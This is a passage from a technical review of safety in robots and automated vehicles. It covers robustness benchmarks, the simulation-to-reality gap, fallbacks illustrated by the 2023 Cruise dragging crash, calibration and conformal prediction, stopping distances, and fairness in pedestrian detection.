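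The researchers left delays out of the final benchmark for a similar reason. A delay of 0.4 seconds had cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%, but the robot can avoid the problem by waiting for its arm to stop before it plans the next movement, as long as nothing else is moving.

### Where the benchmarks disagree

LIBERO-MOR covers more of the system, with 22 changes to images, instructions, reported positions, commands and the scene itself. Two of its seven models, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, both succeeded in exactly 95% of clean runs. Averaged over all the changes, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.38% and AVA-VLA in 49.67%, a difference of 7.71 points that the clean test did not show.

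Covering part of the image reduced success the most, leaving an average of 33% of the successes each model had without any of these changes. Delaying commands left 48%, and changing the friction and mass of objects by up to a factor of two left 70%.

These losses may be overstated. One model, TBD-VLA, lost about a third of its successes under mild motion blur and no more under strong blur. Stronger blur should normally do more damage, so something else about the perturbed runs may have lowered the scores. That would affect the size of the losses more than the comparison between models.

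The two benchmarks also gave different results for errors in the gripper position that the robot reports to its policy. In LIBERO-RIG, such errors had almost no effect on most models, even at 5 centimetres. In LIBERO-MOR, errors of 1 to 5 centimetres cut success rates to an average of 39% of their level without the errors, and even the most resistant model kept only about half. Both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference.

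One possible explanation is where the error enters the software. Cui and colleagues found that a 2-centimetre error halved OpenVLA-OFT's success rate when it reached the controller that moves the arm, and not just the policy. They note that a real sensor fault would usually affect both, so their main result understates the danger.

### Newer policies are more robust

The early LIBERO-Plus results are already out of date. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called ABot-M0 on the standard tasks. It scored 96.75% on the standard test and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. The model in the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reached 89.6% on LIBERO-Plus, also without training on the altered tasks.

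| Policy | All LIBERO-Plus tasks | Camera view | Arm's starting position | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2% | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 55.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with varied training | 79.5% | 92.8% | 30.3% | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni | 89.6% | 84.8% | 85.5% | 98.4% | 94.3% |

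A single robustness score doesn't show which changes a policy handles badly. OpenVLA-OFT and the policy from *Leap-VLA* (2026) have almost the same total score but nearly opposite weaknesses. Leap-VLA would be a poor choice for a ward with changing light, and OpenVLA-OFT would be a poor choice for a robot whose arm may start in different positions. The total also depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks, which is unrelated to how often a particular hospital's lights or cameras change.

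### From simulation to a real robot

All these figures come from simulation. Cui and colleagues don't claim that even their mildest levels match the drift of real robots, so an average success rate of 76.7% doesn't predict how a real robot would perform. Simulated images, friction and contact also differ from real ones. Engineers call the resulting difference in performance the *simulation-to-reality gap*.

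Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, measured the gap between simulated and real performance in more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms. They trained the robot-control model OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation on five tasks, then tested it on real arms and in simulated scenes with unfamiliar conditions. The best version learned partly by trial and error in varied simulated scenes.

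| Task | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two bowls | 68% | 64.6% |
| Place an empty cup | 87% | 51.4% |
| Press a bell | 60% | 50.8% |
| Pick up two bottles | 67% | 30.8% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 72% | 16.2% |
| Average | 70.8% | 42.8% |

The gap between simulated and real performance was small for bowls but huge for hammering, which was the second-best task in simulation and the worst in reality. Hammering presumably depends more on the exact grip and contact, which are hard to simulate. The two tests also varied somewhat different conditions, so the simulator doesn't account for all of the average gap of 28 points.

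Training on varied scenes, known as *domain randomisation*, narrowed the gap. It changes features of the simulation at random so that the real world looks like one more variation. Jin and colleagues tried varying one feature at a time. Averaged over the five tasks, the real robot succeeded in 7% of trials without any variation, 13% with varied lighting, 21% with varied camera positions and 27% with varied table heights. Geometry therefore mattered more than appearance, as it did on LIBERO-Plus. With all five features varied, the robot succeeded in 38% of trials.

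The simulation was much better for comparing training methods than for predicting success rates. Jin and colleagues compared ten combinations of varied features, and ranking them by average result gave the same order in simulation as on the real robot. A developer could have picked the best combination from simulation alone, but would have overestimated how well it worked on the real robot.

Simulated success rates can be accurate when researchers copy one real set-up closely. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) matched the robot, cameras, objects and starting positions of seven real tabletop tasks. The best of six policies succeeded in 65.7% of real runs and 64.9% of simulated ones, and all six ranked in the same order in both. However, the researchers adapted a separate version of each policy to the simulator, so they didn't test whether a policy trained in simulation works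 on a real robot. They also matched only one set-up, so their results don't show that the simulated rates would be accurate for a different table or a worn gripper. Audits that rely on simulation have the same limit.

### Medical software at a new hospital

A similar shift affects medical software when a hospital's scanners or patients differ from those at the hospital that supplied the training data. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* describes a model that helps identify the cause of bleeding in the brain. Its accuracy was 0.79 on the developers' data but 0.65 on data from elsewhere. Clinicians still made better diagnoses with the model than without it, so a model that is less accurate on new data can still be useful.

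*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, found lower performance on outside data in all six. Some drops were small, such as from 92.3% to 91.1% accuracy. In the worst case, a model's sensitivity barely changed when it was tested on older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. At that rate, 30 of every 100 patients without the condition would get a false alarm, instead of 6.

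A model that performs consistently across scanners may still perform worse at other institutions. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* describes a model for detecting a lung cancer biomarker in images of tissue slides. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive slide above a random negative one, was between 0.870 and 0.884 on three scanners at one hospital system, but 0.772 and 0.808 at two other institutions. Chance may explain part of the difference, since those two groups had only 95 and 76 slides, but a test on new scanners alone would not have revealed it.

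A model's AUC can remain stable at a new site even when its specificity falls enough to matter to patients. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, a model had an AUC of 0.980 on biopsies from the laboratory that supplied its training data, and 0.993 and 0.951 at two new laboratories that used different scanners. But at the same cut-off for calling a biopsy cancerous, its specificity was 93% at the original laboratory and 83% at one of the new ones. Before using such software on patients, a hospital can test it on its own past cases and adjust the cut-off if necessary.

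### Stating and testing an operating domain

No machine can be robust to everything, so developers of physical systems usually state an operating domain and show that the system works within it. The domain has to cover the machine's condition as well as the place. For the delivery robot, it might specify dry or damp level floors, a cabinet of up to 60 kilograms, a camera within 2 degrees of its calibrated direction and at least 20 commands per second.

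Cui and colleagues' results can supply such limits, because they include the harshest level of each fault at which a policy still succeeds in at least 80% of runs. For π0.5, the limits include a 15-degree twist of the main camera, a 10-degree calibration error and a 4-degree twist of the wrist camera. A technician can check a robot against these numbers, which is impossible with an average robustness score. However, the 80% threshold is far too low for a machine that could hurt someone, and a stricter one would shrink the domain.

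Testing each condition separately isn't enough if the effects of changes compound. With 11 conditions, each either normal or at one of five severities, there are 6¹¹ combinations, or about 363 million. Testing every pair of changed conditions at every severity takes only 1,375 combinations, which is manageable in simulation. Developers can then test larger combinations drawn at random and repeat the most dangerous ones on a real machine.

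People are harder to include. The LIBERO scenes contain none, and a developer can't set a visitor's behaviour to a chosen severity level. Tests with actors can cover someone stepping out of a doorway, but people may behave differently once they are used to the robot. The operating domain and the evidence therefore have to change with experience. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that robustness results can go out of date when the data, the model or the conditions of use change.

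The machine also has to detect when it has left its domain, so that it can switch to a fallback. A monitor that checks for unfamiliar images may detect dim light or a twisted camera, but it can't detect a calibration error before the robot moves, because the first image is identical to a normal one. To find such faults, the monitor has to compare the movement the software requested with the actual movement. The delivery robot could do this each morning, before it encounters anyone in the corridor, by braking from low speed beside its dock and measuring how far it rolls.

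## Uncertainty, refusal and safe stopping

When monitoring software detects that a robot has left its operating domain, the robot needs something safe to do next. Developers of text models usually treat refusal as the safe default, because declining a request doesn't cause any physical movement. Many machines have no such default, because they are already moving, carrying or supporting something when uncertainty arises. Yang and colleagues list fail-safe behaviour and recovery among the concepts that need a new definition for physical machines.

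### Machines that can't simply stop

Cutting the power is the traditional way to make an industrial machine safe, and it works well for a robot arm with brakes on its joints. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so without power it would fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Agility Robotics, an American company, therefore gave its humanoid robot Digit a *category 1 stop*. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it only afterwards. This lets the robot stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

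A car that stops in a live traffic lane may get hit from behind, or block an ambulance, as some of Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. A robot arm that has pinned someone's hand against a table makes things worse if it holds its position. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no response is safe in every situation.

Stopping a medical treatment can harm the patient. A patient who can't breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes if the ventilator stops. Pausing an insulin pump protects someone whose blood sugar is dangerously low, but a pause of several hours can make someone with type 1 diabetes seriously ill. Many automated pumps therefore return to a preset background dose when they lose contact with the glucose sensor.

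Refusal still works well for medical software that only gives advice, when that advice isn't urgent. If a program can't interpret a mammogram, a radiologist can read it as they would have anyway, and the patient loses little.

### Fallbacks and minimal risk conditions

A *fallback* is what a machine does when it can no longer safely continue its task. A road vehicle's fallback usually ends in a *minimal risk condition*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines this as a stable, stopped state that "reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle reaches that state through a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. In the original 2022 text, a vehicle must perform one when it reaches the edge of its operating domain, when a failure prevents it from driving, and after a crash. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second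 squared and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road.

This definition does not require the remaining risk to be minimal. Koopman (2024) makes the same point about the car industry's definition in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A draft amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more accurate "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

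A machine usually needs several fallbacks, because a fault may also limit what it can still do. The robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors largely owned, had five levels:

| Level | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
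| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop while steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The fallbacks become simpler as the car loses abilities, which makes sense because pulling over requires working sensors and a correct map. After a collision, however, Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying still based on the type of collision it detected.

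### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and fled. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and drove forward again with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

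The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash in an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
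| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another fallback |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

The software's response depended partly on where on the car the impact was. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but after a side impact it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane. It located the impact using the positions of objects it had tracked just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying so low and so close that the laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the car's side. The car was already in the outermost lane, so even a side impact didn't require it to move. But the software's map had the edge of the lane wrong,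 so the software classified the place where the car had stopped as unacceptable.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The software's trouble recognising her as a person didn't cause the dragging either, because after a collision it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Her lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

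The dragging ended because her body was resisting the car's movement and one wheel turned differently from the others. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Even then it took another three seconds to stop, because this fallback slowed the car gradually. If it had braked at the same average rate as it did after hitting her, it could have stopped from its top pull-over speed in less than a second.

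Accounts differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. According to Exponent's summary, it may not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, citing a more detailed page of the same analysis, writes that it would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It was then about 6.6 metres away and travelling at 8.2 metres per second. Hard braking at 9 metres per second squared would take about 3.8 metres, which leaves the software and brakes about a third of a second to respond. Koopman's claim is therefore plausible for a fast system on a dry road, but with little margin. Earlier, nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the car's own predictions for her and the Nissan had been consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for that possibility.

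The case against the pull-over is much clearer. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. An unnecessary wait would have blocked a lane briefly, whereas moving without a good reason could kill someone. Koopman's follow-up, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

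Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driving systems, estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles, and at those rates the chance of doing so without such a collision was between 61% and 95%. Ordinary driving would therefore probably not have revealed the problem, but a test with a dummy lying close to the front bumper might have. Cruise developed an update that would have kept the car still.

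NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, lists 1,113 reported conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five were collisions, and three of those involved injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. By the time the investigation closed, Cruise had gone out of business and NHTSA had penalised it for leaving the dragging out of two crash reports.

It isn't clear that the European rules of 2022 would have prevented the dragging. They forbid a car from resuming normal operation after a crash until its own checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe state. But the Cruise car was performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, which the same paragraph requires, though the general duty to protect human life would still apply. The draft UN rules had a related gap. They required companies to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition but, as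 SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out, not a fallback that ended in an unsafe place or caused conflicts on the way. Companies would presumably still have to report an actual collision under another heading.

### A humanoid that kneels

Agility's newer humanoid, Digit 5, has a fallback that depends less on a correct diagnosis. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It can also move out of the way or stand still, depending on the kind of human presence its sensors detect. A kneeling robot is lower and presumably much more stable, so it is less likely to fall on someone.

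The Cruise software had to work out where a person was after hitting her, whereas Digit 5 only has to detect that someone is nearby and can act before any contact. But kneeling is also a movement, so it takes time and could trap a foot or tip a load. The available evidence is the company's own description and video, which don't show how often the robot fails to detect someone or kneels too late.

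### Turning confidence into action

A robot that slows down or asks for help when it is unsure needs a usable estimate of how unsure it is. *Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a person detector gives 1,000 images a 90% probability of containing a person, about 900 of them should contain one. Developers often sort predictions into groups of similar confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

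error = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |*frequency*_b − *confidence*_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of predictions in group *b*, *N* is the total number of predictions, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference between how often people were present and the average predicted probability.

Average calibration error can hide the errors that matter most to a robot. Suppose hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If the probability that someone is in the way is *p*, the expected harm is 1,000*p* for carrying on and 1 for stopping, so the robot should stop whenever *p* is above 0.1%. Now suppose the detector gives a probability of 0.1% to 10,000 views, and 50 of them contain a person instead of the expected 10. The gap of 0.4 percentage points barely affects the calibration error, but the real risk is 0.5%, five times the level above which the robot should stop.

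Instead of stopping or carrying on as before, the delivery robot can also slow down or look again. Halving its speed cuts its braking distance from 0.5 metres to about 0.13 and gives it more time to resolve the doubt. Looking again can reduce the doubt. Suppose the probability of a person is 10%, and the detector misses 5% of people and raises false alarms on 5% of empty scenes. If the detector reports no person, the probability falls to about 0.6%. A second such result lowers it to 0.03%, if the two looks are independent. Two consecutive images from the same spot usually aren't independent, so the robot should move its camera or use another sensor.

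Asking a person for help is useful only if the robot can wait safely and someone is free to answer. The software that controls movement also needs the robot's confidence estimates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that the benefits of calibration depend on whether later parts of the system act on the uncertainty. For example, calibrating a detector makes no difference if the planner receives only "person" or "no person".

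### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for turning a model's confidence into a rule for when to ask for help. It keeps every option plausible enough to pass a threshold, which the developer sets from past cases. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published KnowNo, a system that uses this method to decide when a robot should ask a person.

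Suppose a nurse gives the delivery robot a sample and says, "Take this to the lab", but the hospital has two labs. The robot's model gives these probabilities:

| Action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Go to the blood lab | 0.55 |
| Go to the microbiology lab | 0.30 |
| Go to the pharmacy | 0.10 |
| Return to the dock | 0.05 |

To set the threshold, the developer collects *n* past requests and has staff record the correct action for each. The score for request *i* is *s*ᵢ = 1 − *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high score means that the model did badly. If the developer accepts an error rate of *ε*, the threshold *q* is the *k*th smallest score, where

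*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 requests and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. Both labs remain, so it asks the nurse which one she means. If only one action had remained, it would have gone ahead.

The correct action is guaranteed to stay in the set at least 90% of the time if the new request comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which keeps the correct action in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will leave more options in the set, so the system will ask for help more often.

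The 90% is an average over all requests, so the robot could be right almost every time on ordinary wards and wrong half the time on a rarely visited one. Its accuracy can also be below 90% when it acts alone. If it acts alone on 700 of 1,000 requests and all 100 permitted errors fall among those 700, it makes a mistake on one in seven. And if a task takes ten decisions, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping the correct action, only about 35% of tasks keep the correct action at every step. The developer can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on whole tasks instead of single decisions.

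Distribution shift breaks the guarantee, because a new request is no longer equally likely to have any rank. Suppose the 99 requests came from day staff, and temporary night staff use other names for the labs. If the model gives the correct action less than 0.25 in 30% of their requests, the correct action stays in the set only 70% of the time. The robot might not ask any more often, so people might not notice. A robot can also cause a shift itself, because its movements lead to situations that weren't in the data.

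Some newer versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold after each mistake, which keeps the long-run error rate close to the target. That is reasonable when a mistake means delivering a sample to the wrong lab, but a robot shouldn't rely on collisions to set its threshold. Very low error rates also require a lot of data. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the developer needs at least 999 past requests, and with exactly 999, the threshold is the worst score among them. A single unusual request in that data could then make the robot ask about almost everything. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to deciding when to ask about an ambiguous task than to keeping a robot from hitting people.

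### A refusal in words may not stop the movement

Developers usually test a chatbot's refusals by reading its answers. That isn't enough for a robot, because the software that moves its joints typically receives only numbers. A model could write that it won't put a metal bowl in a microwave and still output the movements to do it. In some robot policies, movements already depend only weakly on the instructions. One robot carried out its usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters, and in SafeStage, telling policies to work safely barely changed how often they did.

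A robot may also keep moving after its model refuses, because many policies output a batch of movements at once, such as the next two seconds' worth. If the model refuses while computing the second batch, the arm may still finish the first unless something cancels it.

A refusal has to be a command that the controller obeys. For instance, the controller could require a permission signal several times a second and start a fallback action if the signal stops. This also protects against a crashed program, which can't send a refusal. The fallback has to suit the situation. For example, an arm holding a pan of hot oil should put it down before stopping. Testers should score what the robot did, and count a refusal followed by the forbidden movement as a failure.

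### Protective layers around a learned policy

Engineers can add *protective layers* rather than rely on a policy to limit itself. These are separate, usually simpler systems that restrict what the policy can make the machine do. The delivery robot's laser scanner is one. Another might cap the robot's speed, and an emergency button would let a bystander stop it.

Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement once every 1,000 hours, and the scanner fails to stop one in 1,000 of these. If the failures are independent, a dangerous movement goes unstopped about once every million hours. The scanner is also much easier to test than the policy, because it performs only one simple task.

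This calculation works only if the layers use separate information. Cruise's post-collision software relied on the same object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, so it repeated the mistake. The check that eventually stopped the car used wheel rotation, which didn't depend on detecting her.

Humanoid robots have only recently gained such layers. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. Automation World reports that Agility later added a safety controller that meets performance level d, a rating that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

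A protective layer can only enforce limits its designers can specify, such as those on speed, force or distance. The scanner won't stop the robot from delivering the wrong medicine if it moves at a safe speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the more general point that dependable control can't determine whether a robot's goal is appropriate.

### How much distance a robot needs

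One common protective layer stops a robot before a person can reach it. The usual formula for the required distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share their workspace with people. The 2025 edition of the main standard, ISO 10218-2, absorbed that specification. With the allowances combined into one term, the formula is:

*S* = *v*_h(*T*_r + *T*_s) + *v*_r*T*_r + *B* + *C*

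The person approaches at speed *v*_h during the robot's reaction time *T*_r and its stopping time *T*_s. The robot moves at speed *v*_r until it reacts, then travels the stopping distance *B*. The term *C* allows for how far a hand could reach past the sensor's boundary before detection, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the allowances add up to 0.2 metres. The required distance is 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2, or 1.09 metres.

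If a large model has to process the camera image before the robot can react, and this adds 0.5 seconds, the person and the robot get another 1.3 metres closer (2.6 m/s × 0.5 s). The required distance more than doubles, from 1.09 to 2.39 metres. If a fast scanner can stop the robot by itself, the distance stays at 1.09 metres however long the model takes.

The earlier figure of 0.8 metres for the delivery robot applies only to a stationary obstacle. The robot takes 1.3 seconds to react and brake from 1 metre per second, and a person walking towards it covers 2.08 metres in that time. It therefore needs 2.88 metres of clearance before any allowances. At half speed it needs only 1.56 metres, so a protective layer could slow the robot as someone approaches and stop it only when they get close.

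### The cost of caution

A person detector with a 5% false alarm rate that checks ten images a second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds in an empty corridor. If the robot stopped each time, it would hardly move. The developer could require three detections in a row, which would reduce false alarms to about one every 13 minutes if they were independent. But false alarms tend to come together, for instance when a coat is hanging on a door, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for two more images also adds 0.2 seconds, in which a robot and a person approaching each other at the speeds above get half a metre closer.

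Stopping can also cause harm or delay. A patient may have to wait for medicine, and another vehicle may hit a car that brakes unnecessarily. If someone passed Digit 5 once a minute, and it took ten seconds to kneel and stand up again each time, it would lose a sixth of its working time.

Companies also face pressure to make their machines less cautious. Before the crash, Cruise had been heavily criticized because its stranded cars blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane so quickly. A test should measure both injuries and delays, along with how long each stop lasts and who has to resolve it. Developers who count only injuries will tend to choose a machine that stops too often, and they may choose one that moves when it shouldn't if they count only delays. Hospital staff who find a robot in their way every few minutes may start pushing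 it aside or covering its scanner with tape, and then the protective layer no longer works.

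## Fairness when errors cause injury

Safeguards can protect some people less well than others. For example, a delivery robot's laser scanner may stop the robot for someone on foot, but its beam may pass under a wheelchair's footrest. Researchers have several measures of such differences, but they developed most of these measures for decisions such as who gets a loan.

### Two definitions from lending

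Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans for two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group *a*, 800 people would repay a loan, and in group *b*, 500 would. In both groups, the software approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't. It therefore approves 740 people in group *a* and 500 in group *b*.

*Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in both groups. If *D* = 1 means approval and *G* is the applicant's group, the condition is:

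P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *b*)

The bank's software fails this test, with 74% against 50%.

*Equalized odds* compares only people with the same true outcome *Y*, where *Y* = 1 means that the person would repay:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = *b*), for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0

The software passes this test because the rates are 90% and 10% in both groups. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, applies only to people who would repay.

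The bank can't satisfy both definitions without making more mistakes. If it approved 620 people in each group, it would have to turn down 120 people in group *a* whom it now approves, and at least 100 of them would have repaid. In group *b* it would have to approve 120 more people, at least 70 of whom wouldn't repay. Some people would accept the extra mistakes, for example because past discrimination explains why fewer people in group *b* can afford a loan.

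### Why equal braking is the wrong goal

Unlike loans, a robot's braking is not something people compete for. Suppose children run in front of a robot in 3% of encounters and adults step in front of it in 1%. Demographic parity would require the robot to brake equally often for both groups. If it braked in 2% of encounters with each group, it would fail to brake for at least a third of the children who needed it to, and at least half of its stops for adults would be unnecessary.

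For the detector that triggers the brakes, demographic parity adds nothing to equal opportunity. "Selecting" a pedestrian means detecting them, and every pedestrian should be detected, so each group's selection rate equals its true positive rate. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about its own tests of pedestrian detectors and reports only one of the two measures.

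The part of equalized odds that deals with false alarms has no clear meaning here either. A false alarm occurs when the detector reports a person in an empty place, so there is nobody whose age or sex could assign the alarm to a group. This leaves parity of missed detections:

P(missed | child) = P(missed | adult)

Unlike equal braking, this condition concerns something that can injure people.

### Which pedestrians the detectors missed

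In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, an early large test of missed detections, Li and colleagues ran eight research detectors on 8,311 street images from four public datasets. They labelled pedestrians by hand as male or female and as children or adults, and used existing skin tone labels for the one American dataset. They counted a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box and the true box had an intersection over union above 0.5.

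| Comparison | Missed | Missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.89% | 23.75% | 20.14 points |
| Female and male pedestrians | 21.52% | 20.32% | 1.19 points |
| Light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians | 30.15% | 29.71% | 0.44 points |

The first difference is 20.14 percentage points, though the paper gives it as 20.14%. In relative terms, the detectors were 85% more likely to miss a child than an adult.

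Some differences do not show up in the averages. The detectors missed male and female pedestrians about equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of female and 33.2% of male pedestrians. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often than dark-skinned people, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The detectors missed 63% of children at night, but that figure is much less certain than the others because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 71 children.

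Li and colleagues suspect that detectors miss children because children look smaller in the image. If so, the added danger to children depends on the car's speed. A child 1.1 metres tall looks as tall from 39 metres away as a 1.7-metre adult does from 60 metres. Suppose a detector can't find anyone who looks smaller than that, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it can stop in time for either person. It needs about 46 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so it can still stop for the adult but not for the child.

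A single-image miss rate can't distinguish these two cases. A better measure would be the share of each group that a vehicle detects while it still has room to stop.

### From detectors to complete vehicles

The eight detectors are now old, and none was a complete vehicle. A robotaxi takes many images as it approaches someone and usually also has laser scanners and radar, which measure distance directly. A child too small for the camera to recognise may still show up as an obstacle.

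Detecting a child doesn't always prevent a collision. In November 2023, The Intercept reported that, according to internal Cruise documents, a Cruise car in one test detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with its side mirror at 28 mph (45 km/h). A fairness test of the detector would have counted that detection as a success.

Crash records don't settle the question either. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than expected from human drivers, but seven is too few to compare groups. If one of the seven involved a child, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the share involving children would run from less than 1% to 58%.

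### Clothing and posture

Fairness tests usually compare groups that discrimination law protects, such as those based on sex, race or age, but a sensor may have trouble with other groups. Reflective strips help human drivers see a road worker at night, but their glare can confuse a camera. In early 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published tests of automatic emergency braking on three ordinary cars, using an adult dummy in different clothes. Two of the cars hit the dummy in most of the runs, and one of those two did worse when the dummy wore reflective strips. The third avoided nearly every collision. These systems assist a human driver, so the results don't carry over directly to robotaxis, but they come from tests of complete vehicles.

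Unusual movements can cause similar problems. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in accessible design, has described testing several driving models on a simulated junction. A friend of hers moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet, and in the simulation all the models drove on and hit her. After the developers added more images of people in wheelchairs to the training data, the models made the same mistake with greater confidence. Presumably they had learned that wheelchairs travel in the direction the person is facing. This is an anecdote, not a published experiment, but it shows that adding pictures of a group may not help if they leave out how some of its members move.

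Li and colleagues' test couldn't have revealed either problem. They labelled only sex, age and skin tone, and they excluded pedestrians who were largely hidden or less than 50 pixels tall. The pedestrian in the Cruise crash was lying on the road, and such tests also leave out people in that position.

A developer can look for these groups during the hazard analysis by listing who uses the route and what each sensor measures. For the delivery robot, the list might include wheelchair users, people on crutches, and porters hidden behind a trolley. It might also include people who belong to a group for only a few seconds, such as someone kneeling to tie a shoe.

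### When equality makes nobody safer

Once a developer has found a difference in miss rates, the obvious response is to try to remove it. But a small difference doesn't mean that a detector is good at finding the disadvantaged group, as three of the eight pedestrian detectors show:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points |
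| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 points |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points |

CSP had the smallest age difference of the eight detectors. A developer who chose it for that reason would get a detector that misses nearly twice as many children as Faster R-CNN does, and seven times as many adults.

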